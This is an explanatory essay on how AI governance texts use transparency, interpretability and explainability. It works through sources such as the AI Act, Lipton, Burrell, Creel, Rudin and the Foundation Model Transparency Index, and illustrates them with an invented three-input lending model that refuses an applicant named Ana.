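# Transparency, explainability, and global and local interpretability in AI governance texts

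## What the terms are about, and one lending model as an example

Transparency, explainability and interpretability are qualities that laws, technical standards and ethical guidelines call for in artificial intelligence (AI) systems. All three concern what people can learn about a system, such as what data went into it, how it arrives at its results, or why it led a bank to turn down a particular applicant. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, report a count of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, in which transparency was the most common principle. There is much less agreement on what the terms mean. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) complain in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* that policy documents endorse explainability without making clear what it is or how to apply it in different settings. A company with a duty to be "transparent"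 might therefore have to give the public a notice, a regulator a technical file or a customer the reason for a decision, and even a very good notice would not give the customer that reason.

### Models, systems and decisions

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into an output. Its numerical settings, called parameters, come from data instead of from a programmer. The developer chooses the general form of the function, such as a weighted sum or a set of branching questions, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a collection of past examples. Each example often includes the right answer. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the example of a spam filter. People label emails as spam or not spam, training picks up patterns in the labelled emails, and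 the model uses them to sort new ones. A lender can train a model the same way on old loans, where the right answer is whether the borrower repaid.

The resulting rule is hard to read because nobody writes it down. The program code mostly describes how to train and run the model, while what the model has learned is stored in its parameters. Larsson and Heintz therefore doubt that reviewing the code would reveal unfair patterns, which tend to arise from the combination of algorithm and data.

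Models become harder to understand as they grow. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a payment-fraud model that scores about 4.2 million transactions a day by running 87 inputs through 250 decision trees. Each tree applies at most six yes-or-no tests to a transaction and produces a number, and the model adds these numbers together. A tree of that depth can have 64 different endings, so the whole model may contain as many as 16,000 numbers. Anyone can follow a single tree, but nobody can follow all 250 at once and work out how the total will change when one input changes. Neural networks pass their inputs through many layers of arithmetic and don't have yes-or-no tests to follow. Beaudouin and colleagues call the internal parameters of these networks "virtually incomprehensible for humans".

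Beaudouin and colleagues recall that early "expert systems", which ran on hand-written rules, also became too complex for their users to follow. Learning from data is therefore not the only cause of this difficulty, and a learned model can be small enough to fit on one line.

A loan applicant deals with a system, of which the model is only one part. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that existing definitions often blur the boundary between the two. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, which is the computation the parameters fit into. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. These definitions were drafted for neural networks, but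 the distinction also makes sense for simpler models, and it matches the EU's position that a model on its own is not yet a system.

The system is part of a decision procedure that also includes the pass mark, the list of exceptions, and the loan officer who can overrule a score. The European Commission's guidelines distinguish predictions, which estimate something unknown, from recommendations, which a person still evaluates, and decisions, which take effect without human intervention. A recommendation that a bank applies automatically has become a decision. Where the system stops and the procedure begins is open to argument. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions many other drafters have borrowed, described AI systems in 2019 as having a part that acts on the world. Sun and colleagues observe that, on a strict reading, a program that produces credit scores would then not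 be an AI system by itself, because the staff who approve or deny the loan are the part that acts. An applicant who asks why the bank refused a loan is asking about both the system and the procedure around it, so even a perfect description of the model may not contain the answer.

### Who wants information, and what for

The AI Act of 2024 is the EU's main law on AI, and its terms for the organisations involved are useful even outside Europe. According to the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The developers, in the everyday sense of the people who build and train the model, may work for the provider or for a contractor. The Act's definitions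 do not include the affected person, the person about whom someone makes a decision with the system's help.

Each of them wants information for a different purpose. Developers want to find and fix faults, so *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025; XAI is short for "explainable AI") puts technical accuracy and fine detail first for them. The provider needs records to show customers and authorities that the product meets its legal requirements. The deployer's staff need to know when to rely on an output and when to override it. In the payment-fraud case, analysts who review a flagged transaction want to see quickly which inputs mattered. An affected person is likely to ask why the outcome occurred or what could change it, according to *GFGE* (2026), and may want to contest the decision.

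Auditors and regulators examine the system from outside. An auditor assesses whether it is fair, safe or compliant with some norm, usually for someone else's benefit. A regulator enforces the law, and under the AI Act national market surveillance authorities do much of this work. In the fraud case, compliance officers and regulators want tamper-evident logs so they can reconstruct the reasoning behind any blocked payment. Such logs are of little use to an analyst working through a queue of flagged payments.

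Beaudouin and colleagues make the same point with a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to know at once that the car has not recognised the cyclist. The engineers who investigate afterwards need a detailed record of the car's whole decision-making process, and neither they nor the driver could use the other's explanation.

The roles can overlap. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports interview research that found stakeholders do not always fall into clearly separate groups. A bank that builds its own scoring model and uses it on its own customers is both provider and deployer. The roles can also be split between organizations when an applicant would expect one organization to hold both. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a credit agency that runs a scoring system and shares the scores with a third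 party, which then decides whether to grant the loan. The applicant deals with a lender that may never have seen the model.

### Articles, recitals, guidelines and standards

The weight of a demand for transparency depends on the kind of text it appears in. According to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, AI governance texts are mostly ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, and the EU was unusual in choosing binding rules.

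The binding part of an EU law is its numbered articles. They follow a preamble made up of recitals, which give the reasons for the law. Courts consult recitals when an article is ambiguous, but the European Court of Justice held in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) that a preamble has no binding legal force. Nobody can rely on it to depart from the articles or to read them in a way clearly contrary to their wording. So it matters a good deal whether a right to an explanation appears in an article or only in a recital.

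A guideline is an authority's published view of what a law means or how to follow it. The European Commission says its guidelines on the definition of an AI system are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. Guidelines are still risky to ignore. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls a later set of draft guidelines a strong indication of the Commission's likely approach, which national authorities are also expected to follow.

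Technical standards are detailed specifications that standards bodies draw up and organisations usually adopt voluntarily. In the EU, European standards bodies write "harmonised standards" at the Commission's request, and a provider that meets one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. If such standards are missing, the Commission can issue "common specifications" that serve a similar purpose. The AI Act relies heavily on this arrangement for its strictest product duties, which apply to "high-risk" systems in listed categories such as hiring and credit. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the start of those duties depend on the availability of the standards, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation. The final amendment instead sets a fixed date, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives as 2 December 2027 for the category that includes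 credit.

### A working vocabulary

Authors who write about these subjects do not share a vocabulary. Beaudouin and colleagues, for example, treat explainability and interpretability as synonyms, and other authors do not. Comparing one text with another therefore takes a set of fixed meanings:

- *Transparency* is the availability of information about an AI system to a named audience.
- *Interpretability* is how far a person can understand a model directly from its own structure.
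- *Explainability* is how far someone can give a named audience an understandable account of how a model works or why it gave an output, including by methods added afterwards.
- *Global* means concerning a model's behaviour over all the inputs that its developers intend it to handle.
- *Local* means concerning one output, or the model's behaviour close to one input.
- A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a trained model that a separate method produces after training.
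- *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually computes.
- A *feature attribution* is an explanation that gives each input a share of the credit for an output.
- A *counterfactual explanation* is a statement of which changes to the input would have changed the output.

A legal text may use one of these words in another sense, and then its own wording settles what people have to do.

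### The lending model

An invented example, small enough to see whole, helps to keep these notions apart. A lender scores applicants for a consumer loan on three facts, each of which is either 1 (true) or 0 (false):

- S: the applicant has a steady job.
- H: the applicant has a long credit history.
- D: the applicant lives in a certain district.

The score depends on where the applicant lives:

- Outside the district (D = 0), score = 40 + 20S + 20H.
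- Inside the district (D = 1), score = 40 + 20S − 20H.

The lender approves everyone who scores 60 or more. With three yes-or-no inputs there are only eight possible applicants.

| Steady job (S) | Long credit history (H) | Lives in the district (D) | Score | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 | Approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 60 | Approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 80 | Approve |
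| 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 60 | Approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 | Refuse (Ana) |

The model is the scoring formula. The pass mark of 60 is the lender's policy, and the lender could lower it to 40 without retraining the model.

Real scoring models have more inputs than this example, but it is still fairly realistic. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list place of residence and credit history among the data that a creditworthiness assessment may be based on. Real models can also be simple. The European Banking Federation, a lobby group, states in its *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024) that credit scores are mostly produced with traditional statistical techniques such as decision trees and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability.

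The Commission's own departments disagreed about whether a model this simple counts as AI in law. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported that their dispute over logistic regression in credit scoring had delayed the guidelines on the definition. The resulting text places systems for improving "mathematical optimisation" outside the Act and names linear and logistic regression as examples of the methods used. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected, in ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), that this exclusion covers only the optimisation setting, and that logistic regression used to make decisions about people stays inside the law. That seems the better reading, because the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, and if most credit scores do come from such techniques, leaving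 them out would exclude much of what that category covers. The preamble to the Act places systems based on rules defined only by people outside the definition, so the Act would probably not apply if the lender's staff had made up the formula themselves. This example therefore assumes that training on past loans produced the formula, and that the lender's system is a high-risk one.

Ana has a steady job and a long credit history, and she lives in the district. Her score is 40 + 20 − 20 = 40, and the lender refuses her.

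The table contains everything there is to know about how this model scores people, which is more than an applicant at a real bank can expect to learn. It is still not obvious what the lender would have to disclose, and to whom, to be transparent about the model. Nor is it obvious what would count as explaining the model, or as explaining to Ana why she did not get the loan.

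## Transparency: information about a system and sight of its workings

The lender that refused Ana could do at least five things and call any of them transparency. It could tell applicants that an AI system scores them. It could document the system's purpose, data and known weaknesses. It could log every application so that someone can later trace what happened. It could hand over the program code or the model's parameters (usually called weights in neural networks). Or it could choose a model whose workings a person can follow.

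| What the lender does | What that could look like | What Ana might still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Gives notice | A line on the application form about automated scoring | That her district counted at all |
| Documents the system | A file on the system's purpose, training data and error rates | What happened to her own application |
| Keeps records | A log entry: S = 1, H = 1, D = 1, score 40, pass mark 60, refused | Why those three facts add up to a low score |
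| Gives access | A copy of the code and the numbers in the formula | Whether the lender had the right facts about her |
| Uses a model people can follow | A formula with three yes-or-no inputs | Anything, if the lender keeps the formula to itself |

Notice, documentation, record-keeping and access all give people information, so they fit the definition of transparency as available information. A model whose workings people can follow is interpretable, even if nobody outside the company ever sees it. Many authors call interpretability "transparency" too. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that the word is ambiguous in a related way, since it can describe either a property of an AI system or what the people dealing with it know.

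Doing one of these things does not accomplish the others. For example, the AI Act contains a duty to tell users that they are interacting with an AI system. A company whose chatbot opens every conversation with such a notice has met this duty and told users something they may well want to know, but it has not explained any of the chatbot's answers.

A model card is a short standard document in which a developer states what a model is for and how well it performed in tests. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a study of what different groups need to know about generative AI, lists model cards among the tools of explainability. But a card documents the model in general. It would be the same whether the lender had approved or refused Ana, so it doesn't explain the decision in her case.

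Records differ from documentation in when they can be made. A provider that forgot to document its training data can often do it later, but a lender that did not log Ana's inputs on the day may have no way to recover them. A log is also useful even if nobody understands the model. For instance, it can show that the lender used an outdated version.

Developers can give outsiders different levels of access to a model. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about successive language models, notes that assessments of openness distinguish the availability of weights from access to training data, code and technical documentation. An outsider who has the weights can run and test a model, but without the training data will struggle to find out whether the model was trained on the test questions.

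### Why people cannot see how a system works

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* is the usual starting point on opacity, the opposite of transparency. Burrell identifies three sources of opacity. Companies and governments deliberately keep some systems secret. Most people lack the technical training to read code or a statistical model. And some machine-learning models work at a scale and in a way that even experts with full access cannot understand. Burrell traces the third source to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many variables and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

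The distinction is useful mainly because the remedies differ. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) bases a longer classification on this point. Publication removes secrecy, but it does little for a reader who cannot follow a formula and needs a plain-language account or an expert's help. If the model is too large for anybody to follow, neither publication nor training readers will be enough.

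Suppose Ana's lender treats its two-line scoring rule as a trade secret. Its staff can work out any score in their heads, so the model is about as interpretable as a model can be, but it is completely opaque to Ana. The combination is realistic. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its credit models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason for the choice. This helps FICO's analysts, but how much it helps borrowers depends on what the company publishes.

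Lenders can argue that secrecy stops applicants from manipulating their scores. Lipton notes that people can raise a credit rating without becoming better at paying debts, for example by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. If enough of them do it, the score stops predicting repayment. The argument is weaker for facts applicants cannot easily change, and secrecy also protects rules that deserve scrutiny. Publishing the lender's rule might tempt a few people to give a false address, but it would also show everyone that a long credit history counts against people who live in the district.

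Even if the owner of the payment-fraud model published every number in its 250 decision trees, an expert still could not say how it treats transactions in general. The problem is much greater for large language models with published weights.

### What it means to follow a model

Burrell's third source of opacity is the difficulty of following how a model works. Lipton describes three ways a person might follow one, by understanding the model as a whole, its parts, or the procedure that trained it.

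*Simulatability* is the strictest of these. A person must be able to work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters to the output in a reasonable time. Ana's score takes a few seconds to work out this way. What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement, but Lipton thinks human limits restrict how much people can disagree about it.

Lipton also observes that a model's total size can grow much faster than the work needed for one prediction, so there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the model's size and the other on the work per prediction. Scoring one transaction with the fraud model takes at most 250 × 6 = 1,500 yes-or-no tests and some addition, which a patient analyst could do in a day. But the whole model may contain 16,000 numbers, and the analyst would learn little about what the rest of them do by scoring one transaction.

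*Decomposability* requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. The lending model meets this requirement less well. The 20 points for a steady job make sense, but it is hard to see why a long credit history should add 20 points on one side of a district boundary and subtract 20 on the other. A person can therefore carry out every step of a calculation without seeing the sense in one of them.

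Even a sensible-looking parameter can mislead. In Lipton's example of a flu-risk model, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. This is because vaccinated people may already have been more vulnerable before they were vaccinated.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on a new dataset. Lipton wrote in 2016 that modern deep learning had no such guarantee. Algorithmic transparency helps an outsider judge how far to trust the procedure if the lender retrains its model next year, but it reveals almost nothing about how the present model scored Ana.

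Lipton calls all three levels transparency. In the working vocabulary, simulatability and decomposability belong to interpretability, while algorithmic transparency concerns the training process, which ends before the system assesses any applicants. Even specialists use these terms inconsistently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's three names but uses "algorithmic transparency" for models whose mathematical process from input to output can be fully scrutinized. Read literally, that definition includes a neural network with published weights, which does not meet Lipton's definition.

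Lipton's scheme implies that no type of model is interpretable by nature. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a small neural network. A rule requiring lenders to use "interpretable models such as decision trees" would therefore not ensure that their models could be understood unless it also limited the models' size.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) writes from the philosophy of science, sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training, and focuses on opacity that remains for skilled people with full access. Creel objects that being able to trace one path from an input to an output does not make a whole system transparent, because some paths may be trivial, such as one that immediately ends in an error message. Lipton's wording also leaves it unclear whether a person must be able to follow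 one path or all of them.

Creel's alternative divides knowledge of a system into three forms:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the program code carries out that algorithm.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it actually ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

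Each form can be present without the others, which Creel illustrates with examples from scientific practice. Climate models contain many "kludges", local fixes that make the software run but have no theoretical motivation, so the algorithm in the machine may differ slightly from the one the scientists think they are using. In cosmology, members of the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same mathematical function in two standard software packages, and comparing the results exposed coding errors that the field had not known about. When scientists send telescopes up on balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data, and reading the algorithm or the code would not reveal the corruption.

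A person can have one form of transparency into a neural network and still lack another. With the weights and an input image, they could in principle trace the response of every artificial neuron. Creel argues that they would still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed, and would therefore lack functional transparency.

Compared with Lipton, this mostly adds the code and the occasion. Suppose Ana's lender publishes its formula, but the software records a missing credit history as a long one. An applicant in the district with a steady job and no credit history should score 60 and get the loan, but the software gives her 40 and the lender refuses her. The published formula is correct, so only someone who examines or tests the code will find the error.

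Or suppose the formula and the code are both correct, but Ana moved out of the district last year and the lender's address file is out of date. D is 1 when it should be 0, so her score is 40 when it should be 80. Only the record of her application would show the error, and only to someone who knows where she lives. Creel makes a similar point about the scores some American courts use to predict reoffending. If police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, data on past arrests bring that bias into the scores, and inspecting the algorithm or the code will not reveal it.

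### Transparency measured as disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to score transparency. It covers companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), divided transparency into 100 indicators, which it called "concrete, specific, and decidable". Each indicator is a question about what a company discloses and is worth one point.

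The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on their flagship models as of May 2025. The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest result in any edition, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Stanford HAI's announcement of the results, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, reports that these two companies disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or their efforts to reduce those risks.

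| Part of the index | Indicators | Examples of what earns a point | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream (making the model) | 34 | Top sources of licensed data, energy used in training, pay of data workers | 9.2 |
| Model | 30 | Architecture, open weights, evaluations of risks | 13.8 |
| Downstream (use of the model) | 36 | Amount of use, usage policies, protection of whistleblowers | 17.8 |

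Companies disclosed the least about how they make their models. Midjourney and Mistral earned none of the 34 upstream points, and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic earned at most three each.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and adapted the rest, often making them stricter. They also added four companies new to the index, all of which scored below average. Still, some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, one of the three top scorers, had published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but did not a year later.

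The indicators mostly measure disclosure alone. A company can earn a point on energy use by stating that it does not have the figure and naming the supplier that does. This is a sensible way to find out where information is held up, but it does not tell the public how much energy was used. None of the 100 indicators measures whether anyone can follow how a model turns a question into an answer. IBM's score of 95 means that the company published a great deal about its Granite 3.3 model, but a neural network with that score may be just as hard to follow as one with a score of 14.

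The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gives one point out of 100 for open weights. According to its summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five companies that release weights scored higher on average than the eight that do not, but two of the five, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored only 32 and 26. The phrase "transparent but not understood" suits a model with published weights quite well, but it slightly overstates DeepSeek's transparency, because much of what went into its model remains unknown even though anyone can download it.

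One good reason to measure disclosure anyway is that people can agree on it. Two members of the team independently scored every company on every indicator, 1,300 judgements in all, and agreed 89.4% of the time. That level of agreement would be much harder to reach on whether a model is understandable, because the answer depends on who is trying to understand it.

### Seeing, understanding and governing

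Much of the demand for disclosure rests on the assumption that people who can see into a system will understand it and be able to control it. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2016) criticize both parts of this assumption and list ten limitations of transparency as an ideal.

Transparency does not always produce understanding. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with complete access to the system could not say precisely where the problem arose. A system that keeps learning also changes, so even full disclosure of its code and data shows it only at one moment. An organisation can also hide information by releasing too much, for example by answering a request for its records with hundreds of reams of paper.

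The rest of Ananny and Crawford's argument is about power. Disclosure works as a sanction only if the organisation is vulnerable to shame or somebody can force it to change. They give the example of data brokers, whose business has so far withstood calls for openness. Transparency also burdens individuals, who have to find the information, interpret it and act on it. Ananny and Crawford propose looking across a system instead of only inside it, at the people, institutions and rules that the code works with. In Ana's case, that would include whoever set the pass mark at 60 and whoever decided that a lender may use an applicant's address.

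The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers some evidence for their view. Its only sanction is publicity. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the team approached submitted reports, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mostly reflect how much priority each company gives to transparency, and they suggest that policymakers may have to intervene where market pressure is too weak. However, they also report that the first edition informed the AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models, so publicity may have helped to produce a law that can compel disclosure.

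One reply to Ananny and Crawford is that seeing part of a system's workings is often enough. Creel argues this against philosophers of science who would stop trying to see into the most complex models and judge them by their results instead. Full transparency may be impossible, but a scientist who suspects a hardware fault needs only run transparency. Likewise, outside science, Ana can notice that the lender has her old address without understanding how it trained its model.

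Another reply is that the difficulty of following a model's mechanism matters less than it seems. People chose the system's purpose, judged it fit for use and deployed it, and outsiders can examine those choices along with the system's inputs and results. This reply agrees with the argument more than it rebuts it, since both direct attention to the same people and institutions. But it does imply that a lender cannot avoid responsibility for a scoring system by pointing out that nobody understands it.

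Ananny and Crawford do not want to abolish transparency either. They accept that access to code may be necessary for holding a system to account, but deny that it is sufficient. They want anyone who asks for transparency to explain what good it will do to see a given thing. A decade later, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) make much the same demand of AI companies in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, asking what they should publish, for whom, and which decisions the information might support.

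Publishing the lender's formula would do some good on that test. A regulator with the power to ban the district rule could then act at once. Ana could see that the same facts would have earned her 80 points at an address outside the district, although she could not make the lender change the rule.

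## Interpretability and explainability: understanding a model and being given an account of it

An analyst at Ana's lender can read the scoring formula and see how it works. Nobody can do that with the payment-fraud model's 250 decision trees, so the analysts who use it must rely on an account of the model, such as a list of the inputs that counted most against a transaction. In the working vocabulary, the lender's formula is interpretable and the fraud model is at most explainable.

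Many authors distinguish interpretability from explainability differently or don't distinguish them at all. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) lists six papers that equate "interpretable" with "explainable" and eight that clearly separate them. It puts Lipton in both groups, a page apart. Official bodies are no more consistent. NIST, the American standards agency, has defined the words differently in different publications.

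### Rival definitions

The computer scientist Tim Miller treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. According to Graziani and colleagues' summary of his 2019 survey of research on explanation, both mean the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Explaining is an exchange between explainer and recipient that picks out a few causes suited to the context. If the goal is understanding, it matters little whether people reach it by examining the model or by being given an explanation of it.

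The main objection is that the difference between interpretability and explainability matters a good deal to anyone who has to check the result. A list of important inputs produced by separate software can describe the model incorrectly. A person can misread the lender's formula, but the formula cannot be a wrong description of the model, because it is the model.

Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, give another reason to distinguish interpretability from explainability. They call a simple linear regression interpretable because a reasonably skilled user can see how the data lead to the result. But its weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson, so it becomes explainable only when someone adds a method for communicating which weights mattered.

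The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguishes interpretability from explanation most sharply. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines an interpretable model as one whose designers have restricted its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the subject. An "explanation", as the field mostly uses the word, is a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of what an opaque model does. Rudin separates the two because an interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is bound to be faithful. The weak point is her definition of "interpretable". She accepts that no definition fits every domain and describes a spectrum. The spectrum extends to models with only light restrictions, such as a rule that the output must rise whenever a certain input rises, and a model could obey that rule and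 still be impossible to follow.

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim define interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This definition centres on the user, and researchers can test it on real people. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, object that definitions of this kind don't specify what "understandable" means. The definition also doesn't require what is presented to be true.

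Markus and colleagues therefore include truth in their definition of explainability. They call a system explainable if people can understand its model directly or if it comes with an explanation that is both interpretable and faithful. An interpretable explanation is clear and compact, and a faithful one is sound (true to the model) and complete (containing enough information to compute the output). This is a high standard, since it is hard to imagine a compact account of the fraud model that also lets a reader compute its scores.

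The definitions give different answers in quite ordinary cases:

| Case | Interpretable for Miller? | Interpretable for Rudin? | Interpretable for Doshi-Velez and Kim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's analyst reads the formula | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A customer who cannot read formulas gets the same formula | No | Yes | No |
| The fraud analyst gets a clear and accurate summary of why the model flagged a payment | Yes | No | Yes |
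| The fraud analyst gets a clear but false summary | No | No | Nothing in the wording rules it out |

Some philosophers doubt that the two words name a single property. Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that the notion is too unclear to base demands on, and that people mostly want it as a means to other goals, such as avoiding discrimination, which they can often pursue in other ways. For example, a lender could check for discrimination by comparing refusal rates across districts, without understanding its model. But this can't replace every use of an explanation, because it wouldn't help an applicant find out which facts about her to check.

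In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Páez proposes that the field should aim at understanding, which a simplified version of the model can provide even if it is not strictly true of the original. Scientists learn from idealised models in the same way. But they usually know roughly where an idealisation breaks down, while a refused applicant who is given a simplified model does not know where it departs from the original.

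Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue almost the opposite in *What is Interpretability?* (2021). They hold that complexity does not stop anyone from explaining a neural network, because the standard philosophical accounts of explanation apply to it as they do to anything else. On their view, interpretation means turning a difficult explanation into one that is easier to understand. Their account implies that a company could explain its fraud model by handing over 16,000 numbers, and few people who ask for an explanation would accept that. Beisbart and Räz review the debate in *Philosophy of Science at Sea* (2022) and hold that "interpretability" still needs to be clarified, since its meaning depends on what explanation and understanding are.

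A legislator can still choose a meaning for "interpretable", but if a rule doesn't define the word, it could refer to the form of the model or to what some person understands about it. A company can then satisfy one reading while failing the other.

### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

For high-stakes decisions, such as bail, parole and medical treatment, Rudin thinks organisations should stop using opaque models with added explanations and use interpretable models instead. A model is opaque in this sense if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret.

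Rudin calls it a myth that people must necessarily give up accuracy to get interpretability. This matters because much better predictions would be a reason to accept opaque models. She reports that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful inputs, the kind of data lenders have. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results and then correct the data improved performance much more.

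Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. It takes more than 130 factors. A machine-learning method called CORELS produced a list of three rules that performed about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
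- anyone with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everybody else.

Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the example does not compare a simple model with the best that machine learning can do. Rudin says COMPAS's documentation suggests that the model would be interpretable if its owner published it. More relevantly, Rudin reports that standard machine-learning methods do not beat interpretable ones at predicting reoffending either.

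Gyevnar and colleagues disagree, writing that interpretable models are usually less accurate. Markus and colleagues say only that this trade-off sometimes occurs. Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and that a good interpretable model can take a lot of computation and expert work. So it is plausible that an interpretable model can match the accuracy of a less interpretable one on a table of loan applications, but much less plausible on free text. A lender can check this on its own data by building both kinds of model and comparing their accuracy.

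Rudin argues that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful to it, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would equal the model, and nobody would then need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, who can't tell that it is wrong.

An explanation can match a model's predictions while using different inputs, so agreement on outputs doesn't show that it describes how the model works. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. Someone could imitate it fairly accurately with a second model that uses race, then wrongly conclude that the first model predicts an arrest because the person is Black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded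 that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin prefers to call such results "summaries of predictions".

The argument that every explanation must be wrong applies only to explanations meant to replace the whole model. A statement can be true of a model without reproducing it. For example, "With the same job and credit history, you would have scored 80 outside the district" is exactly true of Ana's case, though nobody could rebuild the formula from it. Rudin objects to such counterfactual explanations for a separate reason, which is that they don't help people weigh facts the model never received.

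Explanations can also be accurate and still leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, but it doesn't show how the classifier used them. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look nearly identical.

Judges have to combine a risk score with facts it leaves out, which for COMPAS include how serious the current crime is. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, and they could see it at once if the model were public. Complicated models also make clerical mistakes more likely. If staff have a 1% chance of entering each of 130 answers wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130).

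These are good arguments against COMPAS, but not all of them are arguments against opacity in the sense of a model nobody can follow. Publishing the model would let judges see which facts the score leaves out. People would make just as many typing errors on a fully public form with 130 questions.

Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This seems easier to defend, because it would produce evidence that is missing from the dispute about accuracy, and regulators wouldn't have to decide in advance who is right.

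People may not understand simple models as well as Rudin's argument requires. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) by asking participants to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But showing people a model's workings also made them worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

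Some people won't understand even a formula as short as the lender's. If Ana is one of them, she still needs somebody to put the result into words. Rudin gives lenders a strong reason to choose a model their own staff can check, but they still need to explain decisions to customers.

### Faithful and persuasive explanations

A verbal explanation of a model's result can be persuasive, meaning only that its audience accepts it, without being faithful to the model. An explanation can be both, but a faithful one is not necessarily persuasive.

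Suppose the lender writes to Ana, "You have a long record of borrowing, which suggests that you depend on credit." This explanation is plausible and partly right, since with a short credit history she would have scored 60 points and got the loan. But the formula contains nothing about dependence on credit, and the letter leaves out her district, without which her long history would have helped her. A faithful explanation would be "A long credit history counts against people who live in your district." Ana would probably find this absurd, which is useful because it may lead her to complain about the rule.

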